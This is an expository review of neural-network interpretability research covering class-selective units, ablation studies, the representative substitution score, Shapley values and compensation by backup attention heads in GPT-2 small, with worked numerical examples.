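Morcos and colleagues tested whether class-selective units matter more by ablating units one at a time and comparing each unit's selectivity with the rise in test loss. On MNIST the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. On ImageNet, ablating highly selective maps did no more harm than ablating unselective ones.

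These figures are hard to interpret because selectivity and ablation damage both vary with depth. Selectivity rose from early layers to late ones in the two convolutional networks, while ablation did more damage in early layers in all three networks. Pooling all layers can therefore produce a negative correlation even if more selective units matter more within every layer. Suppose two early units have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2 and cause damage of 5 and 6 when ablated, while two late units have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7 and cause damage of 1 and 2. The more selective unit matters more in each layer, but the rank correlation over all four units is −0.6.

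Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found it in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10. They ablated neurons cumulatively, because most networks have so many spare neurons that removing one rarely has a visible effect. As in the earlier work, selectivity was a poor guide to damage when they ranked all of a network's neurons together. But when they ranked each layer separately, removing more selective neurons tended to do more damage, at least in networks with ReLU.

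Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer of their convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship, and later layers showed no relationship. The two teams used different kinds of network and different measures of selectivity, and one removed single units while the other removed groups, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

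In a larger test, the effect of removing class-selective channels (feature maps) again depended on depth. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, on ImageNet. They divided its layers into four successive modules and ablated channels cumulatively within each. In the first three modules, removing the most selective channels first did less damage than removing channels in random order, but in the last module it did more. This makes sense because the last module is close to the output, where the network has to decide on a class.

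But not every late layer behaves this way. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) found that deleting a selective unit from a late fully-connected layer slightly improved performance, while deleting unselective units lowered it significantly. Networks with both kinds of unit performed better, so they did not conclude that selective units are useless.

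### One unit and 365 classes

Each of these comparisons measures damage over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, looked at each class separately. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom".

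The averages hide this because two classes are a tiny part of the test. There were 200 test images per class, or 73,000 in all, so a drop of 0.2 points means that the network got about 146 fewer images right. "Youth hostel" accounts for 46 of these (23% of 200) and "bedroom" for 30. The other 363 classes together lost about 70 images on balance, roughly one for every five classes. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is simply the average of the class drops, and the two large ones contribute only

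(23 + 15) / 365 ≈ 0.10 points

Other units behaved like the bed unit. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. But removing any single unit in the network's convolutional layers lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

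The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some damage, since chance alone makes a few classes look bad. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions, by rotating the layer's activation space at random, setting one coordinate to zero, and rotating back. Ablating a single unit generally did more damage to the worst-hit class than ablating a random direction did, so the concentration of damage isn't just due to chance.

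Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the earlier finding that removing more selective units lowered overall accuracy less, even though it lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more. If a unit helps with only one of 365 classes, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 100/365, or about 0.27, percentage points, even if the network then gets every image of that class wrong. Removing a unit that adds one point to every class lowers overall accuracy by a full point. Which unit matters more depends on whether the measure is overall accuracy or accuracy on that one class.

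With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, the same limit is 10 points, so averaging hides much less. The negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 is probably due more to the early layers than to averaging.

A unit's selectivity also only partly predicts which class its removal will hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction from the unit's selectivity for each class. On units from two networks that the classifier had not seen, it was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for choosing a class at random.

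The two teams did not ablate in quite the same way. Morcos and colleagues wrote zero into the unit's activation, while Zhou and colleagues set the unit's incoming weights and its constant to zero. In a plain ReLU network the result is identical, because max(0, 0 · x + 0) = 0. Batch normalization can make a difference if it comes between the weights and the ReLU. During testing it subtracts a stored mean m, divides by a stored standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β, so a unit whose weights are all zero outputs

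max(0, β − γm/s)

With β = 1, γ = 1, m = −2 and s = 2, the unit is fixed at 2 instead of 0. This does not affect the result for the AlexNet with the bed unit, which had no batch normalization, but it might affect comparisons between networks with and without batch normalization.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network whose other weights were trained with that unit present, so it can't show whether the network could have learned the task without selective units.

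Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. The index is differentiable, so they could add it to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Twenty copies of each network were trained for every setting. In ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, average selectivity was 0.35 without the extra term, and test accuracy was 51.6%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy by increasing amounts.

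On CIFAR-10, reducing a similar network's selectivity by 60% did not lower its accuracy, and reducing it by about 95% lowered accuracy by roughly 2 points. Even the smallest reward for selectivity significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, which had dropped to about 25% at α = 5.

A network might avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units into directions that combine several units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by comparing the networks' activations using a method that ignores rotations, and found that the penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other. They also searched for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Directions that respond to one class seem to remain close to the output, where the network has to separate the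 classes anyway.

These experiments show that a network can learn to classify images well with little selectivity in its units, but not that selective units are unimportant in networks trained normally. A network trained with the penalty has different weights, so it doesn't make the bed unit in Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet any less necessary for recognising youth hostels. Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), a summary by the same two researchers, also reports that less selective networks are more robust to blur and noise but easier to fool with deliberately manipulated images.

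Ranadive and colleagues followed selectivity through training to find out why networks develop it if it is mostly unnecessary. In ResNet-50, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). It then fell within a few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last. Ablating selective channels in the early and middle modules generally did more damage in those first epochs than later, though still less than ablating random channels.

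They then applied a strong penalty, α = −20, to the first three modules. When the penalty started after one to five epochs, the network learned almost as well as one without it. When they applied it from the beginning, accuracy was significantly worse throughout training. Their explanation is that a network behaves almost like a linear one at the start of training, so later layers can use crude class signals from early layers as a shortcut. On this account, the selective units that remain later are left over from that early stage.

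The timing result is solid, with five networks per condition, but the explanation is less certain. A penalty that strong could disrupt the first steps of training for reasons that have little to do with selectivity, and at α = −1 the penalty's start time made hardly any difference. When the team switched a penalty off after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs, so missing the early surge did not permanently damage it.

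### Activity, selectivity and linear probes

Meyes and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared several measures on the same units. They trained three copies of a small convolutional network, one each on digits, Japanese characters and clothing. For every unit, they recorded how strongly it responded to a class, how selective it was, and how much ablating it changed the accuracy on each class. They turned these accuracy changes into an index like the one for selectivity, where a high value means that ablating the unit harms mainly one class.

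When they mapped all units and coloured the map by each measure in turn, different groups stood out. The units most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active on that class, and neither group matched the units whose removal did the most damage. They conclude that no single measure describes a unit's role. Selectivity describes what excites a unit but leaves out what later layers do with its output. Damage reflects what later layers do, but it can't be used to tell whether a unit is important by itself or merely lies on an important path. The comparisons are mostly visual and the networks are small, so the results are better taken as a warning that the measures can disagree than as an estimate of how much they do.

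The same problem affects linear probes, which predict a class from a weighted sum of activations. Researchers often treat the units that help a probe most as the ones the network uses. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested this assumption on four convolutional networks: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into a grid of 16 equal-sized groups, by how much more each unit responded to that class than to others and by how active it was overall. They trained a probe on each group, then set that group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of answers.

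Probes did well on groups that responded either much more or much less to the target class than to other classes. Ablation, however, did by far the most damage when it removed the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active, and in AlexNet and VGG16 few other groups mattered. In one layer of AlexNet, removing this group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places out of 1,000. For "junco", a small bird, removing a group never lowered its rank by more than 60 places in any layer.

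A probe can use a unit's low activation to identify a class. For example, if a unit is active on every class except juncos, a low activation is good evidence of a junco. Setting that unit to zero on a picture of a junco changes little, because its activation was already close to zero. Hayne and colleagues measured damage on pictures of the target class, which would explain why these groups scored well with probes but did no harm when removed.

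The role of activity is somewhat uncertain, because zeroing very active units can also do damage through spoofing. Replacing their activations with their averages on other classes would have been a useful check.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds the same mismatch with a probe that uses a model's activations to predict whether a factual statement is true or deceptive. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features. Many features that the probe weights heavily don't drive the model's behaviour, although a smaller set consistently affects both the probe and the model.

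### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work supports the class-level result and improves on selectivity as a way of finding the units involved. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, returned to ResNet-50. They used contributions instead of activations, dividing the score of the network's top answer among the channels of a layer. Unlike an activation after a ReLU, a contribution can be negative, so it can show when a very active channel lowers that score.

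They grouped channels that tend to contribute together and found the groups most closely tied to each ImageNet class. For "black widow", ablating the 2% of channels that stood out in the two best-matching groups greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across randomly sampled classes, eliminating accuracy on a class required removing fewer channels when they chose channels by contribution than by activation. Contribution, the better predictor here, already includes an estimate of the channel's effect on the output, which selectivity leaves out.

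*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an audio model that recognises musical genres. Zeroing 26 neurons that respond specifically to classical music and jazz affected classification more, and in a more targeted way, than zeroing random neurons. Accuracy on country and pop went up, which is another reason an overall average can hide what a neuron does.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have been tested less directly. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) identified sets of connected units that represent a visual concept. Ablating these sets in transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, against 0.81 for the same number of random units. But units in such a set are not necessarily selective for a class, and the random units may have had less effect simply because they were less active. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of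 pruned vision transformers, reverses the usual order by first picking the 50 units in the last block with the largest estimated effect on a class, then measuring how well each one separates that class from others.

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) provides the best-controlled comparison. It used a sparse autoencoder to find directions (features) that become active at particular places in the image, whatever the image shows. Zeroing these features in an early block lowered ImageNet accuracy by 13.9 to 18.7 points more than zeroing random features that were active equally often and equally strongly. Matching the activity addresses the concern about Hayne and colleagues' most active groups. The models depend heavily on these position features, even though the features should score low on class selectivity, since a given place in the image can contain any class.

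## What does the representative substitution score measure?

When removing a class-selective unit does little harm to a network, the reason may be that other units in the layer already do the same job. Chen and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2018 and devised representative substitution (RS) to support it. AAAI (2019) lists their paper in a workshop on network interpretability. Unlike class selectivity and ablation damage, RS needs neither labels nor test data. But a high RS score indicates a dispensable unit only if several assumptions hold.

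### How to compute the score

RS begins with an image designed to excite one unit, the target. Chen and colleagues make this image by activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. The procedure starts from random pixels and runs the network on them. It then computes the gradient of the target's activation, which shows for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the activation. After a small change to every pixel in the helpful direction, the network runs again, and the cycle repeats. The weights stay fixed throughout. Erhan and colleagues wrote the goal as

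x* = arg max h_i(x), over images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h_i(x) is the target's activation on image x, "arg max" means the image that makes it highest, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Many units keep responding more strongly as an image gets brighter, so without the limit ρ there may be no maximum. Erhan and colleagues set ρ to the average ‖x‖ of the images in the dataset. Chen and colleagues state no limit and report only that the activation becomes larger after a few rounds.

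An image made in this way may excite many other units too. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second version, independent activation maximization, which looks for the image that maximizes

h_i(x) − average of h_j(x) over the other units j in the layer

In both versions, the network then processes the finished image, and the score is

RS(i) = (number of units j with h_j > h_i) / (number of units in the layer)

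Suppose a layer has four units, and the image made for the first unit (the target) produces activations of 5, 7, 6 and 1. Two units have activations above the target's 5, so RS is 2/4, or 0.5. Now suppose another possible image would produce 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Image | Target | Other units | Target minus average of others | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7, 6, 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |

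Plain activation maximization picks the first image, because 5 is more than 3. The independent version picks the second, and RS falls to zero. The subtraction penalizes a single rival's activation less in a larger layer. With 64 units, each rival's activation counts for only 1/63 as much as the target's, so the subtraction barely penalizes an image that strongly activates a few rivals.

Convolutional layers raise a further problem, because each unit is a feature map with many activations. The comparison needs one number per map, and Chen and colleagues don't specify how they get it. For example, one map with 100 positions might have the value 9 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, while another map of the same size has the value 1 everywhere. The first map is stronger by maximum (9 against 1), but the second is stronger by average (1 against 0.09).

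### RS and class selectivity in four networks

Chen and colleagues compared RS with class selectivity in all their experiments. They used a small convolutional network, a fully connected network and two versions of VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier.

| Network and data | Part of the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Convolutional layers | RS rises with selectivity, less so in deeper layers |
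| The same network | Fully connected layer before the classifier | Selectivity is high, RS mostly zero |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Early layers | Unselective units have low RS |
| The same network | Deep layers | RS hardly varies |
| Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | All layers | RS hardly varies |
| VGG16, ImageNet | All convolutional layers | No consistent correlation |

The small network has four convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128 and 128 feature maps. Chen and colleagues plotted each map's RS against its selectivity for the first and third layers, using both kinds of image. The independent version lowered RS slightly but did not change the pattern. The rank correlation between RS and selectivity was positive in every convolutional layer and was weaker in deeper layers. They show these correlations only in a graph and mention no repeated training runs, so it is hard to judge how stable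 the pattern is.

They also examined one selective unit and two units that responded more strongly to that unit's image than it did. They made an image for each of the three units, and interpreted the images for the two stronger units as containing the selective unit's pattern along with other features. This comes closest to showing that one unit could replace another, but it is a visual judgement about three units.

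The fully connected layer is an exception, because its units are highly selective but have an RS near zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the importance of selective units depends on the layer. The near-zero RS may have a simpler explanation. If the layer has one unit per class, as their description suggests, an image that maximizes one class's score will rarely push another class's score even higher.

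The paper compares layers 1 and 3 with layers 9 and 11 in VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. The representative substitution (RS) score stopped varying much from a certain layer onwards, and the paper takes this as the boundary between layers that extract features and layers that combine them. RS was also nearly flat in the fully connected network, which has layers of 128, 512, 2,048 and 2,048 neurons. The paper infers that this network only combines features and that it generalizes poorly because it lacks layers that extract them. This account is inferred from the flat scores, and neither experiment tests it.

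On ImageNet, layers 3 and 11 of VGG16 had many unselective units with low RS, as on CIFAR-10. But across all the convolutional layers, the correlation followed no regular pattern. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from their other results and that a single metric may not be enough to understand a network.

Chen and colleagues posted the paper online twice, describing the same experiments in slightly different words, so the two entries count as one piece of evidence. In the abstract of a copy on the website DeepAI, selective units have "low RS". This appears to be a mistake, because the results in the same copy show high RS for selective units in early layers.

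### Can the other units replace a selective one?

Chen and colleagues argue that the synthesised image shows what the target represents, and that units that respond to it more strongly have the same representation. When the target is ablated, those units can make up for the loss. On their account, selective units have many such substitutes, so a network can do without them, which would explain why Morcos and colleagues found that ablating them did so little damage.

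A single image may show only part of what activates a unit. Erhan and colleagues started the search from nine different random images for each unit. For handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs, most starts led to roughly the same result. For 20-by-20 patches, they no longer led to a single best image. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels and ImageNet images are larger still, although the networks are also of a different kind. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) developed a method that searches for a batch of images that all strongly activate a unit but differ from one another as much as possible.

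This matters for RS because substitutes for one pattern may not be substitutes for another. If a unit responds to both wheels and faces, an image of wheels will select other units that respond to wheels, but those units may not respond to faces. Morcos and colleagues, whose result RS was meant to explain, had warned that studying units through activation maximization might be misleading.

Even for a single pattern, a stronger response may not carry the same information. Let p and q be the strengths of two patterns in an image, and suppose the target's activation is p and another unit's is 2p + 2q. On an image with p = 1 and q = 0, the target outputs 1 and the other unit outputs 2, so RS counts the other unit as a substitute. But when p = 0 and q = 1, the target outputs 0 and the other unit still outputs 2, so the other unit's output doesn't show which pattern is present.

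RS also misses the most obvious substitute, an exact copy. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a study of networks that compute the same function in different ways, describes making one by duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The two copies always respond equally, but RS counts only units that respond more strongly than the target. If no other unit responds more strongly than they do, both copies have an RS of zero, which Chen and colleagues interpret as "independent and unique".

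A substitute must also influence the same later units in the right way. In an ordinary feedforward network, the units in a layer get their input from the previous layer, so ablating one doesn't change the activations of the others. Another unit can compensate only through its existing connections to later layers.

The same study describes the extreme case of a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. If its incoming weights make it respond strongly to the target's image, it raises the target's RS without affecting the output. Adding four such neurons to the layer whose activations are 5, 7, 6 and 1 would raise the target's RS from 2/4 to 6/8. Trained networks probably contain few units with outgoing weights of exactly zero, but a strong unit's outgoing weights may be small, or may push later units the opposite way. Networks sometimes offset an ablation, but showing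 this requires running one, and Chen and colleagues did not.

Chen and colleagues therefore rely on a comparison with Morcos and colleagues' ablations to argue that selective units are unimportant. On CIFAR-10, ablating selective units did less damage mainly in early layers, where Chen and colleagues also found that these units had high RS. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because two quantities that both correlate with selectivity need not correlate with each other in the way the theory requires.

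A calculation shows how much room there is. Suppose that RS and selectivity had a correlation of 0.5 in the network where Morcos and colleagues found one of −0.428 between selectivity and damage. The correlation r between RS and damage would then have to satisfy

−0.214 − 0.783 ≤ r ≤ −0.214 + 0.783

where −0.214 is the product of the two known correlations and 0.783 is √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.428²)). So r could be anything from about −1.00 to 0.57. RS and selectivity would need a correlation above 0.90 before a negative correlation between RS and damage had to follow.

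A low RS doesn't guarantee that a unit is important either. Kanda and colleagues found that deleting selective units from late fully connected layers hurt performance on the classes those units responded to but improved it on the others. They didn't compute RS, but if it is mostly zero in those layers, as it was in Chen and colleagues' small network, then some units without any substitute help with one class and reduce performance on the rest.

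### The score depends on an arbitrary scale

RS compares the activations of different units as if they were all on the same scale. In a ReLU network, each unit's scale is partly arbitrary, and changing it can change RS without changing the network's outputs. The analysis below is original, not a result from Chen and colleagues or another published paper. It applies a well-known property of ReLU networks to their score.

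For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias (the constant it adds) by α therefore multiplies its activation by α on every input. If its outgoing weights are divided by α, the next layer receives exactly what it did before:

(α h_i) · (v_i / α) = h_i · v_i

Here v_i stands for the unit's outgoing weights. *Path-SGD* (2015) presented a training method whose updates do not depend on this kind of rescaling. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) used the same property to examine ways of choosing which units to remove from a network.

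The best image for the unit stays the same with plain activation maximization, because the image that maximizes h_i also maximizes α h_i. The other units' activations on that image don't change either. The table applies this to the layer with activations 5, 7, 6 and 1.

| Factor α | Target | Other units | RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7, 6, 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7, 6, 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 7, 6, 1 | 0.75 |

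These three networks give identical outputs for every possible image. But under Chen and colleagues' reading, the target is unique in the second network, while any other unit in the layer could replace it in the third.

Ablation scores do not have this problem. Zero ablation removes the unit's entire contribution whatever its scale. In mean ablation, the unit's mean m becomes αm, and the next layer receives αm · v_i/α = m · v_i, as before. In optimal ablation, setting the unit to αc in the rescaled network has the same effect as setting it to c in the original, for every constant c, so the lowest possible damage is the same.

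The dependence on scale goes further than one example. Let M_i be the highest activation that unit i reaches on any permitted image, and let x* be the image that produces it. If another unit j exceeds the target on x*, then

M_j ≥ h_j(x*) > h_i(x*) = M_i

Only units with a higher maximum than the target can count towards the target's RS. The RS therefore can't exceed the share of such units in the layer, and it is always zero for the unit with the highest maximum. One could also rescale every ReLU unit that responds to anything so that its maximum is 1, without changing the function the network computes. Every RS in the layer would then be zero. This reasoning assumes that the search finds the true maximum, so a search that stops after a few rounds may produce exceptions.

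The independent version is also sensitive to scale, and rescaling can change which image it picks. In the earlier example with two possible images, it picked the second, with activations 3, 2, 1 and 0. If α is 0.4, the target's activation on that image falls from 3 to 1.2. The independent version still picks that image, since 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 is greater than the first image's 2 − 4.67 = −2.67. But one unit, with an activation of 2, now exceeds the target, so RS rises from 0 to 0.25.

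*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that when a ReLU network starts from small weights, training keeps the sizes of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights nearly equal. A unit with small incoming weights then has small outgoing weights too, so it probably contributes little to the next layer. RS might predict ablation damage fairly well in such a network, but the reason would be that units with small weights matter less, whether or not they have substitutes.

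Selective units may have high RS simply because their weights are small and their activations weak. Results from Morcos and colleagues make this rival explanation plausible. They compared each feature map's selectivity with the sum of the absolute values of its filter weights, which earlier work had found to predict the damage from removing a map. Selectivity and this sum were negatively correlated on CIFAR-10 and uncorrelated on ImageNet. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that RS was related to selectivity in their small CIFAR-10 network but not in VGG16 on ImageNet. However, the two teams used different networks, and those of Morcos and colleagues had batch normalization, which resets the scale of the activations after the filter. Testing the explanation would require networks for which both RS and activation scale are available.

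Erhan and colleagues had already measured how strongly the image made for one unit excited the others, as RS does. But they first normalized each unit's activations across all the images, which isn't done for RS, so that units that respond to almost everything would not dominate. After this correction, each image mostly excited its own unit. They studied different kinds of network, so their result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' high scores, but it shows that the correction was feasible.

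Similar corrections exist for other scores. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* shows that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder units ranked by the variance of their activations, and that multiplying each variance by the squared size of the unit's outgoing weights prevents this. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proposes a criterion for removing weights that does not depend on scale. On ImageNet networks, removing weights by this criterion matched the accuracy of removing the smallest weights, so correcting for scale need not make a criterion worse.

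Dividing each unit's activation by the highest value it reaches on its own image would remove RS's dependence on scale. No unit could then exceed 1, so the score would have to count something else, such as the units that reach at least half of their own maximum. This would still require no data, because the method already makes an image for every unit. However, it couldn't show whether later layers can use the supposed substitutes.

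### Testing RS against ablation

RS could be useful where the training data is private or lost, since it needs only the network. It also doesn't depend on a choice of classes, so it might find overlapping units whose shared pattern has no label. Testing whether it identifies dispensable units would require comparing it with ablation.

A direct comparison would compute RS and ablation damage for every unit in several trained copies of a network, with zero, the mean and the best constant as replacement values for the ablation. It should correlate the two within each layer, because both may change with depth. If Chen and colleagues are right, ablating units with high RS should do clearly less damage. The comparison should also include simpler predictors, such as the unit's maximum activation and the size of its weights. If RS predicts damage no better than these do, the idea of substitution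 adds nothing to the prediction.

A more direct test of substitution would be to ablate the target alone, then only the units that exceed it on its image, and then all of them together. Suppose ablating the target raises the loss by 0.1 and ablating the other units raises it by 0.4. If their functions are unrelated, one might expect ablating them all to raise the loss by about 0.5. A rise of 1.2 would suggest that the target and the other units can partly replace each other. But ablating units that are not substitutes can also raise the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, so the experiment needs a control with equally active units that do not exceed the target on its image.

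Nobody appears to have published either test as of October 2026. Researchers have scrutinized class selectivity much more closely. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews studies of it and concludes that examining it in single neurons may distract from understanding how a network works.

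## Why can removing an important neuron change so little?

Suppose that two units, A and B, both output 1 when an image contains a certain feature and 0 when it doesn't, and that the network's output is the larger of the two activations. When the feature is present, setting either unit to zero doesn't change the output, because the other unit still outputs 1. Setting both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the output is instead the smaller of the two activations, setting either unit to zero lowers it from 1 to 0, and setting both to zero has the same effect.

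| Network's output | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Smaller of A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The interaction is the damage from ablating both units minus the sum of the damages from ablating each alone. It is positive when the units can replace each other, as in one network, and negative when each depends on the other, as in the other network. Ablating both units causes a damage of 1 in both networks, but the two importance scores add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

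### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members, gives scores that do add up. To apply it to a network, start with every unit ablated and restore the units one at a time in some order. Each unit gets credit for the rise in performance when it comes back. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

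φ_i = average over all orders of [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

Here S is the set of units restored before unit i, and V(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S are intact.

Two units can come back in only two orders. If the output is the larger activation, the unit that comes back first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0. If the output is the smaller activation, the first gets 0 and the other gets 1. Either way, each unit averages 1/2. The values now add up to 1 in both networks, but they are also identical, so we can no longer tell from them that removing A changes the output of one network and not the other. That difference comes from the interaction between the units, which is lost when we average over orders.

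*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) computed these values for whole convolutional networks. It used mean ablation, fixing a filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images, although the paper calls this "zeroing out" the filter. Ghorbani and Zou chose the Shapley value because it is the only way to divide up performance that meets three conditions. A unit that never changes performance gets a value of zero, two units that are interchangeable in every setting get equal values, and when two performance measures are added together, each unit's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two measures.

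Their main test used Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, too many to try removing them in every order. They sampled random orders and concentrated the sampling on filters that might belong to the top 100. For each order, they removed filters from the intact network one by one until performance fell so low that they considered the network to have failed. Stopping early reduced the computation nearly tenfold, which suggests that the network usually failed after losing about a tenth of its filters. The scores therefore mostly describe a filter's effect while most of the others are still in place.

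Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered test accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter to one class, and showed results for four classes, including zebras and carousels. Removing a group of filters chosen by Shapley value hurt performance on the class more than removing a group chosen by ablating each filter alone. This would be expected if single ablations miss units that have substitutes, though it doesn't show which of the chosen filters were substitutes for each other.

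Training can change how much a network depends on a few units. Ghorbani and Zou trained two copies of a smaller network to guess gender from photographs of faces, one of them with dropout. The filters in the dropout copy had Shapley values closer to zero than those in the other copy, and removing almost half of them, starting with the lowest-valued, did little harm. But removing the 30 highest-valued filters still ruined the network's performance, so dropout hadn't made every filter replaceable.

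### Redundancy and compensation

If the output is the larger of A and B, and both are 1, ablating A doesn't change B, so the output stays at 1. This is passive redundancy. Compensation, or self-repair, requires some other component to compute something different because of the ablation.

Suppose a later unit C compensates for A by computing max(0, F − A), where F is another signal that is 1 when the feature is present. The network's output is A + C. On an image with the feature, A is 1, C is 0 and the output is 1. If we set A to zero, C rises to 1 and the output is still 1.

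Ablating A alone gives the same result whether B or C makes up for it. To tell the two cases apart, one can ablate A while holding the other unit at its activation in the intact network. Holding B at 1 changes nothing, so the output stays at 1, but holding C at 0 prevents it from compensating, so the output falls to 0.

Since units in the same layer of an ordinary feedforward network don't affect each other's activations, they can be redundant but can't compensate for one another in this sense. Representative substitution compares only such units, so at best it could detect redundancy.

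Even when nothing compensates for its removal, a redundant component can look important when researchers patch it in and unimportant when they remove it. According to *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, this happens because patching a component changes the output in proportion to the difference between its activations on two inputs, while zeroing it changes the output in proportion to its activation on one of them.

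Suppose a network answers "yes" if the sum of two activations exceeds 2, and "no" otherwise. On one input both activations are 3, so the sum is 6 and the answer is "yes". On another both are 0.5, so the sum is 1 and the answer is "no". Copying either activation from the "yes" input into the "no" input raises the sum to 3.5, which flips the answer. Setting either activation to zero leaves sums of 3 and 0.5, so neither answer changes, even though no other component has compensated for the loss. Each unit therefore appears able to decide the answer alone when measured by patching, but unimportant when measured by ablation.

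The calculation assumes that removing one component leaves the output of the others unchanged. This assumption fails in a transformer, where removing an attention head, for example, can change the output of the MLP layer that follows it. The paper reports results for 39 ablations in small transformers trained on an artificial task. The more the components interacted, the worse the simple theory predicted the result, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 ablations split sharply into those that fit the theory and those that didn't, but the other 25 showed no such split.

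### Backup heads and joint ablation

Language models can compensate for the loss of a component. Wang and colleagues (2023) worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John. They found three attention heads, called name movers, that help write the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads that contribute more when the name movers are removed. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that later layers also compensate for the loss of a whole attention layer, which they called the Hydra effect.

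Rushing and Nanda (2024) then studied compensation more systematically. They traced part of it to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the rescaling amplifies what is left. Another part came from a few neurons in late layers that normally cancel some of an earlier head's effect, and cancel less when that head is removed. They concluded that compensation is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

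Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one averaged 2.57 in the intact model. Ablating all three name movers lowered this margin only to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

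The backups' larger contribution is compensation and not just redundancy, because holding them at their outputs from the intact model while the name movers were removed lowered the margin by another 0.57. About 1.7 of the original 2.57 still remained, so something other than these eight heads must also have kept the model's answer right.

To find backups that nobody has already identified, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each head twice, and take the difference:

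growth = effect with the name movers removed − effect in the intact model

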